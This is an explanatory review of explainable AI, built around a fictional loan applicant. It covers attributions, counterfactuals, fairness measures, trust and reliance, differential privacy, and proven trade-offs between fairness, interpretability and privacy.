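# Fairness, trust and privacy in explainable AI: what the evidence shows

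## What explanations, fairness, trust and privacy mean

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that develops ways to give people information about why an AI system produced an output or how the system works. Any such information counts as an explanation, including a list of reasons, a rule, an example or a description of the data behind the system. The field exists because most modern AI systems learn from data instead of following steps that a programmer wrote, so even their engineers cannot trace an output back through the code. Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara (2025), in *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, connect the field's recent growth with a four-year programme that DARPA, the US military's research agency, began in 2017, and with Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR obliges organisations that use certain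 automated systems to give people "meaningful information about the logic" behind the outputs. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give their reasons for refusing a loan.

Governments and researchers often list explainability alongside fairness and privacy as requirements of trustworthy AI. Each of these words has several meanings, and a result about one meaning may not apply to another.

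### A loan application

Ana, a fictional applicant, asks a bank for a loan. She earns £30,000 a year, owes £8,000 and has spent two years in her job. The bank's model starts from 20 points, adds one point for every £1,000 of income, subtracts two for every £1,000 of debt and adds one for every year in the job. The bank lends only to applicants with at least 51 points, so it refuses Ana, who has 36. This model is simple enough to check by hand, but most real credit models are far more complicated.

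One way to explain the refusal is a feature attribution, which gives each input a score for its contribution to the output. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) gives a formula for models that only add up weighted inputs. Each input's score is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. Suppose the average applicant earns £40,000, owes £5,000 and has six years in the job, which makes 56 points. Ana's income then contributes −10, her debt −6 and her short time in the job −4. These add up to −20, the difference between her 36 points and the average applicant's 56.

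The calculation takes longer when inputs interact. For every order in which the inputs could become known, it records how far each input shifts the expected output when it is added, then averages each input's shifts. The results are called Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory. Lundberg and Lee showed that they are the only additive scores that meet three conditions: the scores sum to the model's output, a missing input scores zero, and an input's score never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more.

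Despite that uniqueness, the bank can still choose whom to compare Ana with, and it need not be the average applicant. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) uses a reference applicant who passes to produce the reasons that lenders must give for a refusal. Suppose that applicant earns £35,000, owes £1,000 and has two years in the job, which scores 55 points. Income now contributes −5 and debt −14. Both calculations are correct, but Ana's main problem has changed from her income to her debt.

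Correlated inputs raise a second difficulty. Suppose the bank also records postcodes, which carry no weight in the model but are correlated with income. An "interventional" calculation varies inputs without regard to their correlations, so it gives the postcode a score of zero. An "observational" calculation takes the correlations into account, so both inputs "get some credit for the model's behaviour", as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) puts it. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) compared the two on a model of loan defaults by changing the details of hypothetical applicants as each set of scores suggested. The changes based on interventional scores lowered the predicted risk of default much more, which makes those scores better for an applicant who wants advice. Observational scores are more useful to someone who suspects that income is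 a proxy for neighbourhood, and neighbourhood for ethnicity.

A counterfactual explanation is a nearby input that would have received a different output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed it as an explanation a company could give without disclosing how its model works. In their example, an applicant with £30,000 would have received the loan with £45,000. The same is true of Ana, because the extra £15,000 brings her to 51 points. Cutting her debt to £500 would also bring her to 51. Which of these changes is the "closest possible world" depends on how one weighs a pound of income against a pound of debt. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several counterfactuals and considering what the person can change. They want explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it and get a better result next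 time. A counterfactual describes only how the model's output depends on its inputs, so the bank is not claiming that a higher income would cause Ana to repay.

The bank could also show Ana a similar past case, that of a customer named Beth who earned £31,000, owed £7,500, had three years in her job and stopped repaying within a year. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) compared this kind of explanation with lists of influential inputs, statements of how far each input would have to change, and statistics about people in the same demographic categories. A past case is easy to understand, but it reveals part of one customer's financial history to another.

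Finally, the bank could tell Ana in a notice, "We trained our model on 200,000 loans we made between 2015 and 2023. We need your income, debts and job history to assess this application. We keep this information for six years and share it with a credit reference agency."

### Explaining the model and disclosing the use of data

The attribution, the counterfactual and the past case are model-facing explanations, which concern the model's behaviour. The notice is data-practice information, which covers what data a system was trained on, what it collects about its users, and who uses those data for what purpose. The notice's sentence about the 200,000 loans is a data-centric explanation, a description of training data written for users. The rest of the notice is a privacy explanation, a short statement of why the system needs particular personal data and what happens to them.

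Ana can have either kind of information without the other. She may know exactly how many points she lost because of her income but not know that a credit agency now holds her application. Beth's case comes closest to providing both kinds, because it is a training record, but Ana cannot learn from it where the bank got its records or what it will do with hers.

DARPA's definition of XAI, which Allana and colleagues quote, covers a system's rationale, its strengths and weaknesses and its future behaviour, but not the handling of data. A table in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi and Miller, 2020) also separates explaining a system from handling data. It lists the European Commission's requirements for trustworthy AI alongside the documents and explanation methods that could support each one. The documents for privacy and data governance are datasheets and data statements,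 which describe data sets. The table lists no explanation method for rules on who may access data.

The two kinds of information also need different checks. A model-facing explanation can be checked for fidelity, meaning how closely it matches what the model does. The attribution for Ana's simple model is exact, but explanations of complex models are usually approximations, and researchers can measure the error by querying the model. Checking whether the bank deletes Ana's file after six years requires an inspection of the bank, because querying the model can't show what the bank does with her file.

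### Fairness, measured and perceived

Group fairness means that a chosen statistic is equal across groups. Suppose the bank receives 100 applications from each of two groups and approves 60 in one and 40 in the other. The approval rates differ by 20 percentage points, so the bank fails the test of statistical parity, also called demographic parity.

Suppose also that 75 people in the group with 60 approvals would repay a loan, compared with 50 in the other group, and that the bank approves only people who would repay. It then approves 60 of 75 good borrowers in one group and 40 of 50 in the other, or 80 per cent in each. *SoK*, a survey of how fairness, interpretability and privacy interact (Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2023), lists two further measures that these decisions satisfy. Equal opportunity compares approval rates among people who merit approval. Equalized odds also compares the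 rates of mistaken approval, which are zero in both groups. The same 200 decisions are therefore unfair by one standard and fair by two others, and the choice between standards depends on matters outside the model, such as why fewer people in one group can afford to repay. Ana's attribution shows none of this because it concerns a single decision.

Individual fairness means treating similar people similarly. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) defines this mathematically. Let d(x, y) be the distance between two people for the task at hand, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let M(x) be the probabilities of the possible outcomes for person x. The classifier is fair if D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair, where D measures how far two sets of probabilities differ. If Ana and another applicant are 0.05 apart, their chances of approval may differ by at most five percentage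 points.

Dwork and colleagues wanted this condition because equal group rates can hide clear unfairness to individuals. The bank could reach parity by approving 20 more people from the disadvantaged group and deliberately choosing those least able to repay. Their defaults would then seem to justify the old gap. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their own condition, which is that somebody has to supply the distances. They imagined a regulator or a civil rights organisation proposing a measure in public. Without a good measure, the condition guarantees almost nothing, and a bank can also satisfy it by refusing everybody.

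Perceived fairness is how fair people judge a system or decision to be, whether or not it is fair. Psychologists distinguish judgments of distributive justice (who gets what), procedural justice (how the decision was made), informational justice (whether the reasons given are candid and thorough) and interactional justice (whether the person was treated with respect). Binns and colleagues measured the first three by asking people how far they agreed with statements such as "The decision-making process was fair". They used invented decisions and explanations, and said they were not studying how faithfully an explanation conveys a model's logic. Such ratings can show that an explanation makes a decision seem fairer, but not that the decision is fair.

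Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, suggest that formal and perceived fairness differ because people compare a decision with their own, often incomplete, picture of how the system works, and may rely on superficial cues when they lack time or motivation. This is a hypothesis from a project in its early theoretical phase. They would require a fair system to pass both a formal audit and an assessment by the people it affects.

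### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude. According to Jacovi and Miller, a person trusts a model when she believes it will meet some commitment, such as accuracy or equal treatment, and accepts that she will suffer if it does not. The bank's loan officer risks a default, while Ana risks being refused a loan she deserves or charged a higher interest rate on it. On this account, experiments that ask people whether they trust a model on a trivial task do not measure trust, because the participants risk nothing.

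A system is trustworthy if it can meet the commitment made for it. Trust and trustworthiness can exist independently. Jacovi and Miller call trust warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. They propose testing this by measuring people's trust, making the model better or worse, and measuring their trust again. If a user's confidence comes from an attractive screen design, it won't fall when the model gets worse.

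Reliance means acting on the model's advice. It is appropriate when the officer follows the advice if it is right and rejects it if it is wrong. Suppose the model is right about 80 of 100 applications. An officer who trusts it completely follows it every time and makes 80 correct decisions. A warier colleague follows 70 of the 80 correct recommendations and overrules 15 of the 20 mistaken ones. She agrees with the model only 75 times but makes 85 correct decisions. An explanation that persuaded her to follow the model every time would raise her trust and reduce her correct decisions to 80. For this reason, Jacovi and Miller count distrust of an untrustworthy model among the proper aims of XAI.

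Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance with objective metrics. They conclude that ratings of trust or confidence do not necessarily reveal it. Even a count of correct final decisions can mislead, because an officer who agrees with good advice may have reached the same view alone. A more recent approach therefore records a judgment before the advice appears and looks at the cases where the two differ:

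| Officer's first judgment | Model's advice | Final decision | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Incorrect AI reliance |

Trust also varies with who trusts whom. Knowles, Richards and Kroeger (2022), in *The Many Facets of Trust in AI*, sorted the literature by five questions, each with three broad answers, which gives 243 combinations. The person who trusts may be a user such as the loan officer, a subject such as Ana, or a controller such as the bank's risk department or a regulator. They may trust the technology, the organisation or wider structures such as law and oversight. Their trust may be based on understanding, social relations or feeling. The goal may be to gain, maintain or restore trust, and the benefit may be better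 decisions, wider adoption or something valuable in itself, such as peace of mind.

Knowles and colleagues found three common arguments that connect trust with transparency, fairness and accountability. The first is that transparency should help users decide when to follow a system. The second is that visible efforts at fairness should persuade the people affected by an organisation's system to accept it. The third is that accountability should limit harm, so that people can feel safe among systems they will never inspect.

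They then coded 57 papers that mention trust from the main academic conference on these subjects, and found that the arguments were often inconsistent. Of 23 papers on fairness, 10 dealt with trust in the technology, although someone in Ana's position can hardly judge a model and would do better to ask who oversees the bank. The papers on accountability contained surprisingly little about regulators. Several papers treated distrust as the right response for now because harms remain unresolved. The coding required a good deal of inference because many papers never define trust. So an increase in the officer's trust is no evidence about Ana's trust.

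### Privacy

Privacy in this setting means protecting at least three things from disclosure. One is the training records, which are Beth's concern. An attacker may attempt membership inference, which means working out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If the data cover only people who fell into arrears, learning that someone's record was included reveals that they were in arrears. Other attacks try to rebuild the records themselves.

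Ana wants to protect her query record, the data she submits to get a decision. Ferry and colleagues describe attacks that recover a model's inputs from its outputs, and *DeepLeak* (2026) cites work in which attackers inferred attributes such as race and gender from the explanation given to a person. The bank wants to protect its model, which a competitor could copy by collecting enough answers. When a bank withholds an explanation "for privacy", it matters whether it is protecting Ana's data or its own model.

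Privacy can also mean that people control their data, so that they know who holds it, can limit its use and can refuse. If a bank keeps Ana's file secure but uses it to sell her insurance, she has lost control of her data even though none of it has leaked.

Differential privacy addresses disclosure, and does so with a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can change what an organisation releases. Take the bank's training records D, and a second set D′ that is identical except that another person's record replaces Beth's. Let M be a procedure with some randomness in it, such as training a model with added noise. *Differential Privacy* (2014) states the condition, which must hold for every such pair and every set S of possible results:

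Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee. At zero, Beth's record makes no difference to the result, and larger values protect her less. At ε = 1 the factor is e, about 2.72, so a result with a 10 per cent chance without her record could have up to a 27 per cent chance with it.

In the interpretation given by *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), a person's taking part changes an attacker's odds of guessing correctly by a factor of at most e^ε, and often by much less. An attacker who starts out thinking a person's record is as likely to be in the data as not can therefore reach at most 73 per cent confidence at ε = 1, but the limit rises above 99 per cent at ε = 5. *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023) points out that a company that advertises differential privacy without giving its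 epsilon tells its customers nothing useful. The number alone would mean little to most of them.

Differential privacy also protects less than its name suggests. If the model shows that people with Beth's income and debts often default, anyone who knows her finances can draw that conclusion about her, whether or not she was in the data. Private training does not protect the record of Ana's query or give her any say over its use. Dwork and colleagues also showed that differential privacy is a special case of their fairness condition, in which databases take the place of people and the distance between two databases is ε times the number of records that differ.

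### Kinds of evidence

Claims about explanations rest on several kinds of evidence. Proofs, including those showing that some of these goals conflict, apply to every model that meets their assumptions, but the model at Ana's bank may not meet them. Researchers also test trained models to learn whether an attribution exposes a biased model or whether explanations help an attacker find Beth. Their results hold for the data, models and attacks they tried and may not hold for others.

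Only experiments with people can show whether Ana finds her refusal fairer after an explanation, whether she understands a notice about her data, and whether the officer catches more of the model's mistakes. But 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices, and seven simulated the AI, so experienced loan officers may behave differently. Studies of deployed systems record what companies tell their customers, but usually not what effect it has. Literature reviews show what researchers have studied. Allana and colleagues, for example, found 57 relevant articles among 1,943 on privacy and explanations, which indicates how much attention the problem has received but not how often real explanations leak private information.

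## What can be proved about combining the goals

A bank that wants to explain its decisions can use a model simple enough for people to follow, or keep a complicated model and explain its outputs afterwards. Researchers have proved results about how each choice affects fairness and privacy, but all of these results rest on assumptions that may not hold for a real bank.

### Simple models and fairness

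Simplifying a model makes it easier to check for bias, but Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) proved in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* that it also makes the model less fair. They assume that an applicant's value to the lender, such as her chance of repaying, depends on her features and not on her group. They also assume that one group is disadvantaged, meaning that it makes up a steadily smaller share of applicants as the value rises, and they rule out accidental ties between averages.

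In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's framework, a simple model sorts applicants into cells by fixing some features and ignoring others, as a short decision tree does. Everyone in a cell gets the cell's average value as a score. The bank lends to the highest-scoring cell first, then the next, until it runs out of loans. Accuracy is the average value of the successful applicants, and fairness is the disadvantaged group's share of the loans. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that if a simple model puts people of different value in the same cell, another model does at least as well on both measures for every number of loans, and better on both for at least one number.

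Splitting one merged cell shows why. Suppose a bank has 100 applicants, ignores their repayment histories and gives them all the same score. The advantaged group has 40 people with good histories and 20 with poor ones, while the disadvantaged group has 10 with good histories and 30 with poor ones. In both groups, 90 per cent of people with good histories would repay, compared with 40 per cent of those with poor histories. The bank now moves the 10 disadvantaged applicants with good histories into their own cell and lends to them first. The table gives the expected share of loans repaid and the disadvantaged group's share of the loans. The last row is for a bank that uses everyone's history.

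| Model | 10 loans | 50 loans | 100 loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| One merged cell | 65%, 40% | 65%, 40% | 65%, 40% |
| Ten disadvantaged applicants split off | 90%, 100% | 68%, 47% | 65%, 40% |
| Everyone ranked by history | 90%, 20% | 90%, 20% | 65%, 40% |

This move works for any merged cell that contains both groups. The harder case is a model whose merged cells each contain only one group. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that such a model must score some advantaged applicants above disadvantaged applicants with identical features. Moving a small, randomly chosen fraction of these people to a new cell then improves both measures.

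The last row of the table shows that more detail alone does not help the disadvantaged group. With 50 loans, ranking everyone by history halves that group's share, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an example with the same pattern. The model that improves both measures has to rank disadvantaged applicants above advantaged ones with the same history. A lender may be able to do this for people from poorer districts, but the law may forbid doing it by ethnicity or sex.

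Simplification also gives a lender a new reason to use group membership. In the example, group membership does not help the bank predict repayment once it knows an applicant's history. If the bank ignores history, it can expect about 73 per cent of the advantaged group to repay and 52.5 per cent of the other, so using group membership makes its lending more accurate but less fair. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that this happens whenever a model ignores group membership and puts people of different value in the same category. They connect this result with a field experiment by Agan and Starr, which found that racial disparities in callbacks to job applicants grew after laws stopped employers from asking about criminal records.

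The proofs depend on the strong form of disadvantage. Kleinberg and Mullainathan constructed a case in which the disadvantaged group has only a lower average value and a simple model cannot be improved on both measures at once. They also left open whether the result holds for linear models, which include the points system at Ana's bank. *Trade-Offs between Fairness, Interpretability, and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Agarwal, 2020) extended the result to models that give yes-or-no answers, again for models built from cells. These results don't apply to a bank that keeps its complicated model and explains it afterwards.

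### Private training and group fairness

Differential privacy and individual fairness are both stability conditions. Differential privacy concerns small changes to the training records, while individual fairness concerns small differences between applicants. A bank can satisfy either condition without the other. It could train its model with differential privacy and still use a hard cut-off at 51 points, so that applicants with 50 and 51 points get opposite answers. It could also treat similar applicants similarly but use a model whose weights reveal Beth's record.

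Group fairness is harder to combine with privacy. Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues (2019) reported in *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness* that differential privacy sometimes rules out exactly equal error rates between groups, even for a learner that knows the whole population. Agarwal found a gap in their proof and proved a stronger theorem in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*. By this theorem, if a training method satisfies differential privacy for some finite ε and always produces a model that is at least approximately fair on whatever data it receives, then every model it produces gives everyone the same answer.

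The proof starts with two neighbouring data sets, D and D′, which differ in one record. Suppose the training method M can produce a particular lending rule h from D. Differential privacy requires

0 < Pr[M(D) = h] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) = h]

The probability on the right therefore cannot be zero, which means the method can also produce h from D′. The bank could then replace a second record, then a third, until no original record is left, and h would remain a possible result at every step. So if the method can produce h from one data set, it can produce h from all of them, and h has to be fair on all of them.

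The only rules that can pass that test are lending to everyone and lending to no one. Any other rule h gives different answers to some two people, so it must refuse somebody in one group and approve somebody in the other. Suppose it refuses people like Ana and approves people like Carl, who belongs to the other group. Suppose also that nearly everyone in Ana's group resembles her and repays, while nearly everyone in Carl's group resembles him and defaults. On these data h refuses the good borrowers and approves the bad ones, which is unfair by any of the usual group measures.

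Requiring only approximate equality does not avoid this result, because h fails by a wide margin on the imagined data. Dropping the requirement that every possible model be fair does help, because the theorem counts a model as possible however unlikely it is. If two data sets differ in 200,000 records and ε is 1, differential privacy allows the probability of h to be e^200,000 times smaller on one than on the other. A bank could reasonably accept a risk that small. Cummings and colleagues showed that a learner can be private and, with high probability, approximately fair.

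Another way to avoid the conflict is to use a slightly weaker form of differential privacy, which adds a small number δ to the right-hand side of the inequality. A result with probability up to δ can then disappear when one record changes, which breaks the chain from one data set to the next. *Differentially Private Fair Learning* (Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues, 2019) presents two training methods that use this weaker form to combine privacy with equalized odds. The simpler one needs each applicant's group to make a decision, while the other does not. Agarwal also suggests restricting the kinds of population a method must handle, but leaves open whether the conflict would remain. Researchers have to measure how much accuracy private training loses in practice.

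Privacy is not always to blame when a fair model is inaccurate. Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2021), in *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints*, proved that for some populations equal opportunity alone makes every model no more accurate than a constant answer. One of their examples, scaled up to 800 loan applicants, looks like this:

| Group | Recorded feature | Applicants | Would repay |
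|---|---|---|---|
| First | Absent | 300 | 45% |
| First | Present | 100 | 75% |
| Second | Absent | 200 | 75% |
| Second | Present | 200 | 80% |

The most accurate rule refuses only the 300 applicants in the top row and is correct for 550 people. But it approves 36 per cent of the good borrowers in the first group and all of those in the second. The bank could equalise these rates by refusing most of the second group, but its decisions would then be correct for at most 413 people. Its best fair option is to lend to everyone, which is correct for 520.

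This conflict arises only when people with the same recorded features can have different outcomes. If the features fully determined who would repay, a perfectly accurate model would also satisfy equal opportunity. Real credit data are never that informative, but Pinzón and colleagues also give a condition under which a fair model can be more accurate than one that gives everyone the same answer.

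### Attributions as tests of fairness

If a feature attribution gives ethnicity a score of zero, that proves very little about whether a complicated model is ethnically biased. Suppose a bank lends to everyone in a northern postcode and nobody in a southern one. If 60 of 100 applicants from one ethnic group live in the north, compared with 20 of 100 from another, the bank approves 60 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second.

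The interventional Shapley value of ethnicity is nevertheless zero for every applicant. The model doesn't use ethnicity, so adding it never changes the output, and postcode accounts for the whole difference from the average output. Because 40 per cent of all applicants succeed, the Shapley value of postcode is +60 percentage points for anyone in the north and −40 for anyone in the south.

An observational calculation, which takes correlations into account, gives ethnicity +10 points for everyone in the first group and −10 for everyone in the second. These scores show the link between ethnicity and postcode, but an auditor cannot tell from them whether the model uses ethnicity directly. A nonzero score also does not prove that approval rates differ, because a bank might use ethnicity to equalise them.

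The attributions do show the gap in approval rates, but only when averaged over each group. Each applicant's scores add up to the difference between the model's output for her and its average output. The average total is therefore +20 points in the first group and −20 in the second, a difference of exactly 40 points. An auditor needs to know everyone's ethnicity to calculate this, and could use that information to compare the approval rates directly.

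Equal opportunity depends on who would have repaid, so even the approval rates cannot show whether the bank satisfies it. An attribution cannot show this either, because it is calculated from the model, the applicant's details and some reference data, none of which includes whether Ana would have repaid. Her scores would be the same either way, so she cannot learn from them whether the bank was wrong to refuse her. At most, an odd score for debt might lead her to discover that the bank has the wrong figure for what she owes.

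Attributions can also mislead people about the model itself. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied attribution methods with two properties, completeness and linearity, in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus the average output over the reference data. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the score it would have if its function were the whole model. Interventional Shapley values and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up a model's rate of change along a path from a reference input to the applicant's input.

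Suppose a model uses only income. Its two reference applicants earn £20,000 and £60,000 and get 40 and 80 points, an average of 60. Ana earns £30,000 and gets 50 points, so completeness fixes her income attribution at −10. Two versions of the model could give all three people these same points but differ near Ana's income, where each extra £1,000 adds a point in one version and subtracts a point in the other. Ana's attribution is −10 in both, so she cannot tell from it whether a small pay rise would help.

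Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this trick always works for a sufficiently flexible class of models. Choose any behaviour near the applicant and any score. Some model in the class has both, because its output for distant reference applicants can be adjusted until the score comes out right. It follows that no test based on the score alone can guarantee better results than random guessing. In their notation,

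specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

When a test checks whether a model responds to ethnicity, its sensitivity is how often it detects a response when there is one, and its specificity is how often it finds none when there is none. Both refer to the worst case among all the models considered. A coin toss achieves 50 per cent on each, and no test that uses only the attribution can raise one without lowering the other by at least as much. So an input that scores zero may still affect the output, even though an interventional calculation always gives an unused input a score of zero.

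The theorem requires a highly flexible model class, such as large neural networks, and some reference data outside the range of changes that interest the user. It does not apply to linear models, and it does not establish whether the models banks train behave as badly as the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also examined a family of simple curves. Even there, the score had the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of the models, under the distribution they chose. In their experiments with neural networks trained on real data, both attribution methods performed close to random guessing. The researchers recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly. For example, Ana's bank could enter several higher incomes and see how her score changes.

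### Recovering an applicant's data from an explanation

Linear models escape the theorem because their attributions are so informative, and for the same reason those attributions can reveal private data. Completeness and linearity together fix an input's score φ in a linear model:

φ = w(x − mean)

Here w is the input's weight, x is the applicant's value and the mean comes from the reference data. Anyone who knows the score, the weight and the mean can solve for x. Suppose a lender gives half a point for every £1,000 of income and the average income is £40,000. If Ana's income score is −5, her income in thousands of pounds is 40 + (−5 ÷ 0.5) = 30.

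An outsider can work out the weight and the mean by applying for loans. An application with an income of £50,000 gets a score of 5, and one with £60,000 gets 10. The extra £10,000 adds five points, so the weight is 0.5 per £1,000. At that weight, a score of 5 means an income £10,000 above the mean, so the mean is £40,000. The outsider then needs only Ana's explanation. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI*, describe published attacks that work this way. The attacker learns how scores relate to inputs from their own queries, then applies this to a report that another customer has shared or that someone has stolen.

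The exact calculation requires an unrounded score and a weight other than zero. If the lender rounds scores to whole points, Ana's −5 shows only that she earns between £29,000 and £31,000. In more complicated models, several inputs may produce the same score, and one input's score may depend on the others. Researchers have to test how much an attacker can recover from such models, because the algebra does not establish it.

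The choice of calculation also affects privacy. In the postcode example, the interventional score for ethnicity is zero for everyone, so it reveals nothing. The observational score helps an auditor notice the proxy, but it is +10 in one group and −10 in the other. Anyone who obtains an applicant's report can therefore tell her ethnicity, which the auditor wants to protect.

### Explanations of a privately trained model

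If a bank trains its model with differential privacy, it can explain that model as often as it likes without weakening the guarantee for its training records. This is because any further calculation preserves the guarantee as long as it does not use the records again. Ferry and colleagues list this property, called immunity to post-processing, among the main strengths of differential privacy.

The proof is short. Let g be the procedure that turns a model into an explanation, and let T be any set of possible explanations. Let S be the set of all models from which g produces an explanation in T. Getting an explanation in T is then the same event as training a model in S, so

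Pr[g(M(D)) ∈ T] = Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] = e^ε × Pr[g(M(D′)) ∈ T]

The explanations have the same ε as the model. They may still reveal more about the model than its decisions alone would, but Beth's protection never falls below what ε guarantees.

Many explanation methods break the condition because they use records. A Shapley value needs reference data, and if the bank uses its customers' data for this, private training does not protect that data. Suppose the reference data are 1,000 customers with an average income of exactly £40,000. Beth, who earns £31,000, asks the bank to remove her, and the average rises to £40,009.01. Anyone who has recovered both averages from the bank's explanations can work out the total before and after, and the difference is Beth's income.

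Patel, Shokri and Zick (2020), in *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy*, therefore give the reference data a separate privacy guarantee. Their method fits a simple linear approximation around each applicant and adds random noise at every step. Each new explanation adds to the total privacy loss. To slow this down, the method starts each calculation from explanations already released, which adds no privacy loss because it is post-processing. A bank could avoid the problem by comparing everyone with an invented applicant, as long as it chose that applicant without looking at its records.

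None of these measures protects Ana's query record. The guarantee compares two sets of training records while her application stays the same, so it doesn't limit how much the explanation changes when her application changes. Even if the bank trained its weights with a very small ε, the outsider could still work out Ana's £30,000 income from an income score of −5, because the outsider can discover whatever weight the bank uses.

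The bank could in principle extend the same kind of guarantee to queries, so that changing an applicant's details would hardly alter the probability of any explanation. At ε = 0.1, Ana would then be almost as likely to receive any given explanation as someone who earns £100,000. That would hide her income but make the explanation useless to her, because a useful explanation has to depend on the applicant's circumstances. The bank therefore needs to protect explanations in other ways. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday regard explanation reports as sensitive data in their own right. On that view, the bank should guard Ana's explanation as carefully as her application.

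## Tests of whether explanations reveal or hide unfairness

Researchers test how well explanations reveal unfairness by training models on public data sets and comparing the explanations across groups, without asking people to judge the explanations. Many of these tests use Adult, a set of US census records used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year.

### Dividing a group gap among inputs

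An ordinary attribution explains one applicant's score. Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for fair machine learning*, adapted Shapley values to explain the gap between two groups. Their calculation has two steps:

1. Divide each person's output by their group's share of the population, and put a minus sign in front of the results for one group. The average over everyone is then the gap between the groups' average outputs.
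2. Calculate Shapley values for these weighted outputs in the usual way, and average each input's values over everyone.

The inputs' contributions add up to the gap between the two groups, because both groups have the same expected output before any inputs are known and the full gap appears once all the inputs are known.

For a points system like the one at Ana's bank, each input's contribution to the gap in average scores is its weight times the difference between the group averages. Suppose one group earns £42,000 on average and owes £5,000, while the other earns £38,000 and owes £7,000, and both have spent equally long in their jobs. Their average scores differ by eight points, four from income and four from debt.

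Begley and colleagues applied the method to a model trained on the Adult dataset, whose average predictions for men and women differed by 0.193 on a scale from 0 to 1. Marital status contributed more to the model's accuracy than any other input, but also contributed heavily to the gap. A developer who sees both figures can consider whether the extra accuracy justifies using marital status.

They then retrained the model so that sex no longer affected its output. The contribution of sex fell to zero, but the contributions of marital status and family relationship rose, and the gap shrank only to 0.184. The old and new models agreed on more than 98 per cent of the test cases. As in the earlier postcode example, the zero score for sex hid the gap, but the sum of the contributions still showed almost all of it.

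The contributions show which inputs account for the gap between groups, but not why the groups differ. *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024), an overview of the field, points out that dividing a disparity among inputs ignores possible causal links between them. If low pay forces one group to borrow more, some of the four points assigned to debt are due to income. A large contribution also does not prove that the model is unfair. When Begley and colleagues corrected the Adult model, marital status still widened the gap between the groups, but sex and family relationship narrowed it by almost the same amount.

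Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026), in *Shapley meets Rawls*, added statistical tests for the gap and for the inputs behind it. On the same census data, they traced unfairness between men and women to age, working hours and, again, marital status.

### Explanations that are worse for some groups

People who run this kind of audit assume that the explanations are equally good for everyone. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested that assumption on four data sets in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*. They trained a linear model and a neural network on each, explained both with four methods, and measured fidelity as the share of cases in which the explanation's prediction matched the model's. One of the methods, LIME, fits a simple linear model to the original model's behaviour on inputs close to one person's data. The table gives LIME's fidelity gaps for the neural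 networks, in percentage points.

| Data set | Prediction | Groups | Worst group's shortfall from average | Average gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | High income | Two, by sex | 6.9 | 20.6 |
| LSAC | Passing the bar exam | Five, by race | 21.4 | 12.2 |
| MIMIC | Death in intensive care | Two, by sex | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Recidivism | Reoffending | Two, by race | 0.9 | 2.4 |

For the linear models, which LIME can approximate more easily, no group fell more than two points below the average. The figures for the Adult dataset imply that men, who make up about two-thirds of the records, got the worst explanations, so the minority did not always fare worst.

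Fidelity gaps can distort an audit. Balagopalan and colleagues proved that if an auditor examines a simple model in place of the real one, the error in the measured approval gap equals the difference between the simple model's average errors for the two groups. Suppose a bank approves 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other, while the simple model approves 60 and 55 per cent. The simple model's average error is zero for the first group and 15 points for the second, so a gap of 20 points looks like a gap of five. Developers can also deliberately build an unfair model whose explanations look fair.

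Retraining the explanations to concentrate on the cases they got wrong reduced but did not eliminate LIME's gaps for the neural networks on three of the four data sets. Balagopalan and colleagues got mixed results from making the underlying model fairer. On the bar exam data, the average gap in how often a decision-tree explanation matched the model's answers fell from 7.4 points to 0.8, but the average gap in how well it ranked people rose from 5.8 points to 7.0.

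In *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) tested six attribution methods on three data sets, covering German borrowers, students and US criminal defendants. For one measure of fidelity, they left the five inputs that an explanation ranked highest unchanged, added a little random noise to the others, and recorded how much the prediction changed. A large change means that the explanation missed something important. Fidelity differed significantly between groups in 11 of 36 comparisons. For stability, they added noise to every input and recorded how much the explanation changed. Stability differed between groups in five of 36 comparisons.

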